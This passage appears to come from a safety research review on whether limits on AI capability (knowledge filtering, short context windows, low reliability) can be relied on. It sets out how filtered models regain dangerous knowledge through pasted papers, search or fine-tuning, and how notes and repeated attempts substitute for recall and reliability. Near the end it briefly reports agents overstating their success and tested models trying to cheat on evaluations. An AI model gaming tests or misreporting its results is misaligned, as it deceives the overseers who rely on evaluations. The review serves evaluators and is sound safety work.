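One safeguard, circuit-breaking, did reduce open-book performance. It is a form of training applied after pretraining. When the model processes text on a chosen subject, circuit-breaking pushes its internal activity in a direction unrelated to the normal one, but it leaves the processing of harmless text unchanged. Models with circuit-breaking often failed to answer even when the answer was in the prompt. Circuit-breaking disrupts the ability to work with facts on the subject, including those supplied by search, whereas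 filtering removes only the facts from training. However, no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested, alone or in combination, withstood fine-tuning followed by the open-book test.

They also tried to replace the missing knowledge with falsehoods by mixing deliberately wrong biology papers into the final stage of training. This was not convincingly better than filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false papers made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better. By August 2026 there had been little progress. The unsolved problems listed by Casper and colleagues include building a defence that stops open-weight models from using retrieved information and also survives fine-tuning.

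### When a model adds something to a document

O'Brien and colleagues qualify their open-book result in a footnote. If a model can find dangerous information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool, so the model is likely to offer limited extra help. This is a claim about a difference between two people:

gain from the model = P(success with the model and search) − P(success with search alone).

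The open-book test does not measure how much a model helps someone who already has the abstract. Its questions were meant to be trivial for a nonexpert holding the abstract, so that person should almost always answer correctly without the model. A filtered model that passes shows that it can repeat what the abstract says, which is enough to refute the claim that it cannot answer such questions.

A model adds more when a person cannot get the answer just by finding a document and reading it. The person may not know which terms to search for or may not understand a technical paper. The answer may also depend on combining several papers or applying a general result to a particular problem. In these cases, a model trained on the field's literature would seem to have an advantage over one that has access to it only through search results.

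Ordinary, unfiltered models can offer a large gain over search. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use several leading models with novices who had the internet but no AI. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets that allowed a comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that they provided much more than faster searching.

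In one task, all the novices received the key paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues say the task therefore tested interpreting a paper more than finding one, and that this probably reduced the advantage models could give. All of these tests were done on paper or on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in a physical laboratory, where access to models did not raise the share of novices who completed the main sequence of tasks.

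Zhang and colleagues' result counts against a general version of O'Brien and colleagues' qualification, because people with search still gained a great deal from models. But the relevant knowledge had not been filtered out of those models. The value of a filter is the gain from an unfiltered model minus the gain from a filtered one, and Zhang and colleagues measured only the first. Casper and colleagues call for a comparison between models with and without knowledge of a field, with both using search on complex, realistic tasks. They point out that human experts search their own field better than nonexperts do, and that nobody had directly tested whether the same is true of large language models.

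Studies of search in other fields offer some indirect evidence. *RARE* (2026) measured how much retrieved documents improved the answers of GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, in several subject areas. The improvement ranged from 7 to 33 percentage points and was largest where the model knew least, as one would expect if documents substitute for knowledge. On patent questions, though, the search found all the evidence more often than the model answered correctly, so understanding the documents was harder than finding them.

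*Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) provides a second comparison, using 250 specialist questions on inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers or other drivers compress fuel until its nuclei fuse. With search, the average score of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 rose from 34.7 to between 48 and 50, depending on the search system. It still scored below the four best models, while GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, gained little from searching. Gemma 4 knows less physics than the leading models and is probably also worse at reasoning, so either could explain the remaining gap. Comparing filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model would avoid this problem.

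Small models can be surprisingly bad at using what they find. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) tested a model with 7 billion parameters, about the size of the Deep Ignorance models. It could answer 18.5 percent of the questions without help. Ordinary search results raised its accuracy on the other questions by 8 percentage points, but lowered its accuracy on those it already knew by 51.2 points. The net effect was

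0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 ≈ −3 percentage points.

Even when the model always received the right passage, the net gain was only 4.2 points. With that passage, it answered about 15 percent of the questions it had not known, a share calculated from the published figures. Differences between the tests probably explain much of the contrast with the Deep Ignorance result. This test required the model to produce the exact answer, whereas O'Brien and colleagues let their models choose from a list and used questions designed to be easy with the passage. How fully search replaces knowledge thus depends heavily on the task, and O'Brien and colleagues tested one that favoured search.

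### Keeping the knowledge for trusted users

The second qualification applies to closed models, which stay on the provider's servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without the dangerous knowledge, keep that knowledge in a separate database, and connect the two only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. Anonymous customers would get a model that knows little about the subject. This arrangement relies on the model's ability to use documents, the same ability that weakens the safeguard in an open-weight model.

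The arrangement works only if untrusted users cannot supply the documents themselves. A customer who has found a relevant paper can paste it into the prompt, and the filtered model will use it just as it would use a document from the database. The provider can screen prompts for such material, but would then rely on a control argument, since the model could help if the screen failed. The database gives the most protection when its contents are hard to get elsewhere.

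Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe another way to serve the two groups. They attach small modules to the main network and direct most of what it learns from virology papers, for example, into a virology module. The provider then switches that module on for trusted users and off for everyone else. In a test with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language, a model with one module switched off performed about as poorly in that field as a model trained on filtered data. This took one training run, while separate filtered models would have required five.

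Trusted users of a modular system get a model that has learned the field, which may be better than one that can only look it up. The earlier weakness remains for untrusted users, who can still paste in a paper when the module is switched off. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on about half a million tokens, and found that their method resisted this roughly as well as filtering did. They expect that an attacker with much more data could recover part of it.

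### Newer ways of keeping a model ignorant

Since the Deep Ignorance study, researchers have mostly tried to remove dangerous knowledge more thoroughly or make it harder to restore. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep or discard a gardening article that contains two sentences about an infectious disease. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead remove only the relevant words. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 as much computing power to predict medical text as well as their largest word-filtered model, compared with about 1/30 to match a model trained with whole-document filtering.

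Rathi and Radford measured how well their models predicted medical text, answered exam questions and replied to common health queries, and how much fine-tuning would restore the lost ability. None of these tests gave the models a passage containing the missing medical knowledge. An open-book test would be especially interesting because their most effective variant replaces medical words with a placeholder. A model trained this way has had little training on those words even as input, so it may have trouble understanding a medical paper. There is a hint of this in their results, where the filtered models repeated medical terms from the questions but almost always used them wrongly.

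In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) go further by training the model against the subject during pretraining. They filter out medical documents, then use some of them every 50 steps to make the model slightly worse at predicting medical text. A model with about 1 billion parameters trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. However, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 percent of the tokens used in pretraining.

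These amounts are much smaller than the 300 million tokens that failed to bring the Deep Ignorance models up to the level of unfiltered ones. One likely reason is that Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the model predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered one did, and a model can probably learn a field's style and vocabulary well before it learns the facts. They also measured success by text prediction, exam answers and fine-tuning. Since their method trains the model against medical text, it might impair reading as circuit-breaking does, but only a test that supplies passages to the model could show that.

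Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from amino-acid sequences instead of ordinary text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but left their other abilities largely intact. Fine-tuning on viral proteins restored the lost performance for at most about $80, even in the largest model. Protein models cannot use search to recover missing knowledge, but the limit still failed because further training could restore it.

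| Study | Subject removed | Largest model (parameters) | Main tests of what remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to threats | 6.9 billion | Questions with and without a passage; fine-tuning |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion | Text prediction; questions without a passage; fine-tuning |
| Roland and colleagues | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, specialised code | 5 billion | Text prediction; fine-tuning |
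| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1 billion | Text prediction; questions without a passage; fine-tuning |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | Predictions about proteins; fine-tuning |

The later studies thus concentrate on an attacker who retrains the model, although supplying a document takes less skill. Even perfect removal would not guarantee protection against retraining. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model has learned nothing from the excluded data and still recovers the missing knowledge in a single step of fine-tuning. How fast a model relearns depends on both what it knows at the start and how its training responds to new data.

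### Who holds the missing documents

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model's training data does not block every route to a dangerous outcome, because the model can still get the information from an outside source, either in a passage it is given or through fine-tuning. That source can be another model, as Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* by combining models that were each safe when tested alone. Filtering the training data and controlling every such source would together close these routes.

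That control is hard to achieve for the text that filters remove. Pretraining documents come largely from the public web and published papers, so most of what a developer discards is available to other people too. Fine-tuning requires a large, well-chosen collection, and that requirement may be enough to stop an attacker with little money or expertise. Search may require only one good document and a person or system able to recognise it. Filtering may therefore help mainly by weakening abilities that a single document cannot supply, such as connecting findings from thousands of papers or noticing what a novice has misunderstood. The open-book questions, each written from one abstract, did not test those abilities.

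## Written notes and indexes in place of recall

A search tool supplies facts already written down. A long project also depends on information learned along the way, such as which attempts have failed and why. People keep much of this in their heads, but a language model cannot, because its parameters do not change with use.

### The context window

During a task, a model can draw on what it learned in training and on its context window, the text it can take in at one time. The window holds the instructions, the conversation so far and the output of any tools, up to a fixed number of tokens. Text outside the window doesn't affect what the model writes next. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that the company's programming interface keeps nothing between requests, so the scaffold must resend the earlier conversation each time.

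Limited context windows were once a reason to doubt that models could carry out long projects, harmless or harmful. A weeks-long cyberattack generates far more text than a window holds, and a model that has lost the first week's findings seems unlikely to finish. There was still good reason for this doubt in November 2025, when Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) described making steady progress across many context windows as an open problem. It compared the problem to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, with each new engineer remembering nothing of the previous shift.

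In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn against confusing the length of a model's context with the length of the tasks it can do. The context window is a property of the model, the number of steps depends on the task, and whether information from one step is still available at a later one depends on the whole system, including its scaffold. The claim that a short context window limits a system to short projects therefore assumes that the system has no other memory, such as written notes.

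### From summaries to indexed stores

The simplest substitute is compaction. When the context window is nearly full, the model summarises its work so far, and the scaffold replaces the older text with the summary. The results depend heavily on what the model keeps. On BrowseComp, a web search test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43 percent however large a compaction budget Anthropic gave it. With the same setup, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 68 percent and Opus 4.6 reached 84 percent. Anthropic says the newer models are better at selecting what to keep, but they may also be better at searching, and these scores do not separate the two effects.

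A summary also permanently discards details, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that it is hard to know which ones later steps will need. The paper proposes keeping a complete log of the session outside the context window, so that the scaffold can retrieve any part of it.

Note files give the model more control, because it writes to them as it works and reopens them when it needs them. In one of Anthropic's examples, models played a Pokémon video game. After 14,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files, mostly records of what characters had told it, and was still in the second town. Opus 4.6 had 10 files sorted into folders, including a list of lessons from its own failures, and had won three badges.

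Condensing notes can make them less useful. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) finds that models do not reliably turn past episodes into general lessons that stay useful. Agents that could choose to keep, delete or merge their records kept them by default, and did better than agents that had to merge them. But records that are never condensed keep growing, and the agent must then find the relevant part.

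Retrieval stores and indexes address that problem. A retrieval store holds many short entries and returns the few that best match a query, usually by similarity of meaning. An indexed store adds a catalogue, like a library's, that tells the agent where to find an item by its name or number. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes such memory as turning recall into recognition. With a shopping list, for example, a shopper can read what to buy instead of remembering it, even though their memory is no better.

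### The Library Theorem

*The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) works out exactly how much an index helps under simple assumptions. It treats the context window as a page. The agent's records fill N such pages outside the window, and the agent can read one page at a time.

Suppose that the pages are in no particular order and that the item is equally likely to be on any of them. The agent may find it on the first page, the last or any in between, so the average number of reads is

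(1 + 2 + … + N) / N = (N + 1) / 2.

Now suppose that the pages are in order and that the agent has an index. The top page of the index divides the records into b ranges and points to a lower index page for each one. Every index page the agent reads cuts the remaining possibilities by a factor of b, which Mainen calls the branching factor. The number of reads is at most

⌈log_b N⌉ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up and the final 1 is for the page that holds the item.

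Without an index, an agent looking for one page among a million needs about 500,000 reads on average. With an index whose pages each hold b = 100 entries, it needs four. The first index page narrows the search to 10,000 pages, the second to 100 and the third to one, which the agent then reads. The size of the context window matters only because an index page has to fit inside it. A page of 5,000 tokens holds 100 index entries of 50 tokens each, so with pages of that size, four reads can reach any part of a five-billion-token record.

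The difference builds up over a project because the record grows as the agent works. If an agent starts with nothing, then adds one page and looks up one item at each step, 1,000 steps of unordered search take about 250,000 reads on average, while the index with b = 100 takes at most 2,899. These figures exclude the work of keeping the index up to date. Mainen assumes this work is small, and treats whether models can build good indexes as a separate, unanswered question.

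The theorem is about how much work it takes to find an item. It assumes that the agent recorded the item, knows what to look it up under and follows the index correctly.

### Where the index worked and where it failed

Mainen tested the prediction with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In each trial, the model received a four-digit number and had to give the matching four-letter code. The codes were random, so the model could not have learned them in training. Each page held ten number-code pairs.

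| Number of items | Median pages read, no index | Median pages read, with index |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 | 6 | 1 |
| 200 | 9 | 1 |
| 500 | 21 | 1 |

At 500 items there are 50 pages, for which the formula predicts an average of 25.5 reads. The model gave the right code in 94 percent of trials under both conditions, so the index reduced reading without reducing accuracy. The count of one read leaves out the step in which the model fetches the table of contents, so it slightly overstates the index's advantage. The median total text processed, which includes that step, still fell from 25,005 tokens to 1,832.

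To check that the model was using the index, Mainen shuffled the entries so that they pointed to the wrong pages. Accuracy at 500 items fell to 58 percent, well below the result with no index. An agent that relies on its notes is exposed to errors in them, whether the agent introduced them or somebody altered the files.

A stronger model needed the index less. When the pages were in order but had no table of contents, GPT-4o-mini read a median of 21 pages at 500 items because it lost track of which pages it had ruled out. GPT-5.4 needed only five because it repeatedly halved the range of pages left to search. Reasoning ability can therefore partly replace an index, although searching with the index took only one read.

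The index failed badly in one case. Mainen replaced the random codes with encyclopedia facts about English words and gave GPT-4o-mini a two-level index. Accuracy was 90 percent with 100 items but 27 percent with 200. In 22 of the 30 trials at 200 items, the model used up its 100,000-token limit, mostly without opening any page of facts. Mainen suggests that the model recognised the subject and answered from its training instead of looking the facts up. He recommends letting models build indexes but leaving the lookup to an ordinary program.

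The failure seems to have required both familiar facts and a longer lookup procedure. With the same facts but a single-level index, the same model was right every time at 200 items and 90 percent of the time at 500. The two-level index also worked well on random codes. Mainen did not report whether GPT-5.4 fails in the same way.

### The same model with and without notes

Looking up a code is easier than managing one's own notes because the experimenter has already decided what to record. Khan and Lipizzi (2026) left that decision to the model in *Memory in the Loop*. In a six-turn conversation about planning a trip, a user mentioned five lasting requirements early on, such as being vegetarian, and at the end asked the model to list them. By then the model could no longer see the requirements, because it had access to only the last four messages. Khan and Lipizzi ran four OpenAI models, from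 GPT-5 nano to GPT-5.5, five times under each condition.

Without notes, no model recalled any of the five requirements in any run. Warning the models that earlier messages would disappear made no difference. With tools for saving and retrieving notes, average recall rose to between 3.6 and 4.8 out of five. Because the models, the conversation and the window stayed the same, the memory tools and the instructions for using them account for the improvement.

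The remaining errors came from duplicate notes. The store kept all 244 notes that the models saved, but the models could not see what they had saved earlier, so they often saved the same requirement again in different words. Their single query at the end returned at most eight notes, and duplicates crowded out some of the requirements. When Khan and Lipizzi made the store silently reject near-duplicates, the averages rose to between 4.8 and 5.0, with a perfect score in 18 of 20 runs.

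Another condition did at least as well without memory tools. Khan and Lipizzi told the models to end every reply with a list of all the requirements so far. The latest list was always within the last four messages, and all 20 runs scored five out of five. This costs more as a conversation grows because the model has to write the whole list every time. After 25 turns, it cost 23 to 58 percent more than having no memory, while the store that rejected duplicates cost at most 26 percent more. But if the list of facts is short, a model can repeat it to keep the information available after the original messages have left its window.

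Gains on harder tasks are smaller. Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a related search test, rose from 60.4 to 67.2 percent when Anthropic gave the model a folder for notes.

### Shopping tasks that build on one another

Most work in a real project is more like making a decision that has to fit earlier ones than reciting a list. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues, November 2026) reports a matched comparison on tasks of this kind, using 40 shopping tasks from a benchmark called MemoryArena. Each task has six steps, and later purchases may depend on the features, prices and preferences involved in earlier ones.

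At each step, the model received fixed background information, the current question and up to three records from a memory system, but not the earlier conversation. The test software then stored the question and the model's answer for later use. Waseem and colleagues tested three memory systems (Mem0, Hindsight and Acontext) and a no-memory condition, each with three models. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 4 × 3 × 40 × 3 = 1,440 runs. The table gives the average share of the six steps that a run completed.

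| Model | No memory | Mem0 | Hindsight | Acontext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.178 | 0.343 | 0.303 | 0.204 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.306 | 0.378 | 0.375 | 0.344 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.229 | 0.228 | 0.256 | 0.233 |
| All three | 0.238 | 0.316 | 0.311 | 0.261 |

The best system, Mem0, raised progress from 0.238 to 0.316, or from about 1.4 steps to 1.9. The benefit depended heavily on the model, as Mem0 nearly doubled GPT-5.5's progress but did not improve Gemini 3.5 Flash's. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether Acontext's small overall gain is statistically significant.

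Only eight of the 1,440 runs completed all six steps, five with Mem0 and three with Hindsight. Memory may still have helped, because success on single steps was so low that full completion would have been rare under almost any memory system. A model that completes each step with probability 0.316, independently of the others, completes all six about one time in a thousand. Even at 0.9 per step, it would complete all six only 53 percent of the time.

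### Why stored information goes unused

Information helps a later step only if the system saves it, finds it again and acts on it. Each stage can fail separately. Waseem and colleagues stored each question and final answer but not the reasoning, so the records omitted any option the model had rejected unless the answer mentioned it.

The test software searched for records using the current question as its query, but a question about one product may have little in common with the record of an earlier choice that limits it. Mem0 retrieved nothing in 27 of its 360 runs. The limit of three records makes the problem worse, because by the sixth step a model may need details from five earlier answers.

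The model must also use the records it receives. Acontext returned the most, nearly 15 per run, but an automatic check marked only 15 percent of them as used. Mem0 returned about 11, and the same check marked 84 percent as used in the runs where it found any. The check is only a rough guide because it relied partly on words shared between the record and the answer. Still, the percentage marked as used fits the pattern of results better than the number of records does.

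An agent can fail to use information even when it is still in the context window. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, call this "behavioral state decay". In one of their customer-service tests, a passenger claimed to have Gold status, but the airline's records showed an ordinary membership. The agent saw the records but later paid compensation based on the passenger's claim. A larger window would not have prevented this mistake, because the agent already had the correct information.

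The shopping study's design limits how far its results extend. All the tasks come from one field, and the memory starts empty each time, so the study could not show benefits that build up across projects. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers without human checks, and a step counted as complete if it scored at least 0.6 out of 1. Hindsight's results with GPT-5.5 are less certain than the others because a backup search method took over at least once in every task. Most importantly, no condition gave the models the full conversation, so the study cannot show how much of the remaining failure came from poor memory and how much from tasks the models would have failed anyway.

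### Teams of agents on long projects

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reported that Claude had written the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. The work produced 13 million lines in the proof language Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. That is far more text than any current context window holds, so the agents must have relied on material outside their windows to continue the project.

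Ten months earlier, the same company had said that getting models to work steadily across many context windows was an open problem. A safety argument from late 2025 that relied on models losing track of long projects would have been out of date by September 2026.

Mathematics also suits this kind of memory unusually well. Once the proof checker Lean has accepted an intermediate theorem, another agent can use it by name without knowing its proof. The growing proof is an accurate record of the work because Lean keeps false results out of it. An agent breaking into a company's network has no comparable guarantee that its notes from last week are right or still current.

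In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) described a second run in which 1,000 agents with a shared database reproduced the formal proof. The run took less than 30 hours, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *“全球最强模型”又刷新了，但这还是给人用的吗？* (2026). This was about nine times as fast as the September run, but the September team also had only dozens of agents, an earlier model and different tools.

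The two runs show that a system with external memory can sustain a project of this size, but not how much the memory contributed, since neither account compares the same team with and without its shared records. The Pokémon example has the same weakness, because the better notes came from a much stronger model. Chen and colleagues list how to divide credit between models and scaffolds among the field's main unsolved measurement problems.

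### Measuring how much recall a store replaces

An evaluator can isolate the effect of memory by running the same model on the same tasks with memory on and off. A further condition, in which the whole history stays in the window, shows what the model could do if it had lost nothing. The share of recall that the store replaces is then

(score with store − score with neither) / (score with full history − score with neither).

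A share of 1 means that the store fully substitutes for keeping the history in view. Assuming a model with the entire trip conversation in view would list all five requirements, Khan and Lipizzi's first store replaced 72 to 96 percent of the lost recall, and the version that rejected duplicates replaced 96 to 100 percent. The share can't be calculated for the shopping tasks without a full-history condition, or for a project too long for any context window. For such a project, an evaluator would need shorter versions of the task.

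A test of whether notes help an agent must not add other help at the same time. Wu and colleagues added a second model that kept notes on an agent's work and reminded it of relevant facts. This raised Sonnet 4.5's score on a set of command-line tasks from 37.6 to 45.9 percent. But the second model was Opus 4.6, which is stronger than Sonnet 4.5 and might have given useful advice without any notes. When Opus 4.6 did the tasks with another copy of itself as the note-taker, the gain was 2.4 points, or two more tasks out of 85.

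A control on their customer-service tasks supports this suspicion. Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.0 percent of the tasks alone, 61.2 percent with the full system, and 60.8 percent with a second model that gave reminders but kept no notes. Most of the gain on this measure therefore came from the reminders. The stored notes mattered more when Wu and colleagues weighted the three types of customer service equally, because reminders without notes then produced only about half of the gain.

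Switching off one part of a memory system can also mislead evaluators, because another part may compensate for the loss. *RecMem* (2026) tested a system that keeps raw conversation, summaries of episodes and a list of separate facts. Removing the summaries lowered its score on questions about long conversations only slightly, from 81.10 to 79.94, because the list of facts contained most of the same information. Removing the facts lowered it to 70.58, and removing the raw conversation lowered it to 51.88. An evaluator who removed only the summaries might have concluded that the system hardly needed memory.

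For a safety test, "memory off" has to mean that the model cannot pass information forward. Removing a dedicated memory tool is not enough if the model can still edit files. Anthropic built its own memory tool from a text editor and a command line. The trip-planning models did not need even those, since they kept their notes in their replies.

External memory comes closest to fully replacing recall when the agent needs a specific item, has recorded it correctly, and knows when and how to look for it. Such items include codes, requirements, proved theorems, and the passwords and network addresses that an intruder collects. External memory replaces recall only partly when the agent must guess in advance what will matter, combine several earlier decisions, or notice without prompting that an old fact is relevant to a new problem. Better models have narrowed some of these gaps, so a low score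 with one model and memory system is weak evidence of how another pair will perform.

Because notes need lasting storage, an operator can block this substitute by wiping an agent's files and conversation after each short session, as long as the agent cannot write anywhere else. This would also prevent the long projects that people want agents for. It offers no protection with an open-weight model, because the person running the model controls the storage.

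## More attempts and larger budgets in place of reliability

A model that usually fails at a dangerous task can look safe. If it breaks into a test network only once in a hundred attempts, an evaluator might conclude that no attacker could depend on it. That conclusion relies on a single limit, the model's low reliability. An attacker can try to make up for this by running the model many times, or by giving each attempt a larger token budget so that the model has room to correct its mistakes.

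### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1 percent, it takes 230 attempts for that chance to reach 90 percent. When p is small, the number needed is about 2.3/p, so a model that is half as reliable needs about twice as many attempts. If an attempt costs a few dollars and failure has no consequences for whoever is trying, low reliability offers little protection.

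The formula can be badly wrong if p is an average over many tasks. Suppose 60 percent of tasks are impossible for a model, and it succeeds at the rest 2.5 percent of the time. Its average success rate on one attempt is 0.4 × 2.5 percent = 1 percent. After n attempts at each task, though, the share it has solved is 0.4 × (1 − 0.975^n), which never exceeds 40 percent.

| Attempts per task | Solved if every task has a 1% chance | Solved if 60% of tasks are impossible |
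|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 36.8% |
| 230 | 90.1% | 39.9% |

Ten attempts per task barely distinguish the two cases. An evaluator needs separate results for each task, with many attempts at each, to tell them apart.

A short run of failures on a task is weak evidence that a model cannot do it. A model that succeeds 26 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of failing ten times in a row. An evaluator who sees ten failures therefore cannot confidently rule out a 26 percent success rate, and a model with that rate has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in its next ten attempts.

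Repetition is less useful when attempts fail for the same reason, because they are not independent. Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026) studied agents working through simulated company networks in *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*. They counted a retry as mere repetition if the agent changed its commands or tools but kept the assumption that had just failed. A hundred retries of that kind may be little more likely to succeed than one.

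### Finding the right answer among the wrong ones

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how many more problems language models solved when given repeated attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects, the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent of the issues with one attempt at each and 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 percent.

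If the model had had a 15.9 percent chance of solving each issue on each attempt, five attempts would have solved 58 percent of the issues and 250 would have solved practically all of them. Five attempts actually solved 29.6 percent, so the issues must have differed greatly in difficulty, as the tasks do in the last column of the table above. Some tasks were too hard for a model to solve even with many attempts. On a set of programming contest problems, every model in the older Pythia family solved none in 10,000 attempts, while the same number of attempts raised the score of one small model, Gemma-2B, from 0.02 to 7.1 percent.

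To estimate success for a given number of attempts k, Brown and colleagues generated a larger number N for each problem and counted the correct ones, C. The chance that k attempts drawn at random from the N include a correct one is

1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k),

where "N choose k" is the number of ways to pick k items from N. With 5 correct attempts out of 250, ten attempts have an 18.6 percent chance of including one. Averaging this over all problems gives a measure that programmers call pass@k. It counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so it assumes that somebody can tell which one.

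For the software issues, a verifier checked attempts automatically by running the project's tests. Mathematical word problems had no such check, so Brown and colleagues used the usual alternatives of taking the most common answer or having another model score the answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer for 82.9 percent of problems with 100 attempts per problem, and for 98.4 percent with 10,000. But the accuracy of the best selection method rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent, because it usually failed to pick out the additional right answers.

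Newer models show the same dependence on feedback. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models token budgets far above the usual levels and let them submit up to 999 answers within an attempt. Most of the researchers were at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. In one condition, the software reported whether each answer was correct. In the other, it only acknowledged the submission.

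| Benchmark | Gain from repeated submissions (points) | Gain from a larger token budget (points) | Increase in budget (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 14.4 | 0.3 | 16 million to 30 million |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10.4 | 1.3 | 7.3 million to 10 million |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 6.4 | 11.7 | 1 million to 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 17.3 | 11.9 | 64,000 to 5 million |
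| HealthBench (medicine) | 14.2 | 0.3 | 16,000 to 10 million |

On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether it was right and 9.3 when it was not. Even the smaller gain is an overestimate, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was correct. Counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A small pilot suggested that having a model choose among the answers could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks, so selection without a verifier may have improved since 2024.

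Computer-checked mathematics is close to ideal for repeated attempts. In Anthropic's two runs on Fermat's Last Theorem, the agents lost only time and computing power when the checker Lean rejected a proof. These runs do not isolate the effect of repetition, because the agents also divided the work and shared results. Better models can also make repetition less necessary. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, so further attempts could raise that score by at most two percentage points.

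Verifiers can also be wrong. Lohrasbi and colleagues studied agents that used the same model to act and to judge whether the action had worked. An outside model rated these judgements 0.92 out of 1 for caution when they reported failure but 0.70 when they reported success, which suggests that the agents reported success too readily. No human checked the judgements, so the scores do not show how often the agents were wrong. A model may also pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it. Every model that AISI tested for cheating on its evaluations tried to cheat.

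### Longer attempts

A larger token budget allows more attempts or longer ones. A longer attempt helps most when the model can detect a failed step and retry it. If a task has 32 steps that each succeed 95 percent of the time, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.95^32, or 19 percent, without retries. One independent retry per step raises the success rate to 99.75 percent for each step and 92 percent for the whole task. If failed steps can't be detected, several copies of the model can vote on each step instead, as in the Towers of Hanoi test in the next section.

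Until late 2025, larger token budgets did little to improve models' performance on cyber tasks because models tended to lose track of their work or get stuck. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this was changing. AISI and the security company Irregular gave models budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual and used compaction to keep long attempts going. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the 50-million limit, a run cost about $10 on average and at most $60.

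The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. The larger budget is 25 times the smaller one, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. At the same pace, gaining another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

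An attacker could also spend 50 million tokens on 25 short attempts of 2 million each. If the model has a 5 percent chance at every task, the probability that at least one short attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.95^25, or 72 percent, compared with 30 percent for one long attempt. But if the model averages 5 percent because it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, 25 short attempts still give it only a 5 percent chance. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget into several attempts worked best for self-contained questions and worst for tasks, such as computer intrusion, in which the model acts on a computer system that changes as it works.

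Short attempts fail partly because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each of 289 cyber and software tasks with the time a skilled person would need. The tokens required grew roughly as a power of the human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1. A task that takes people ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

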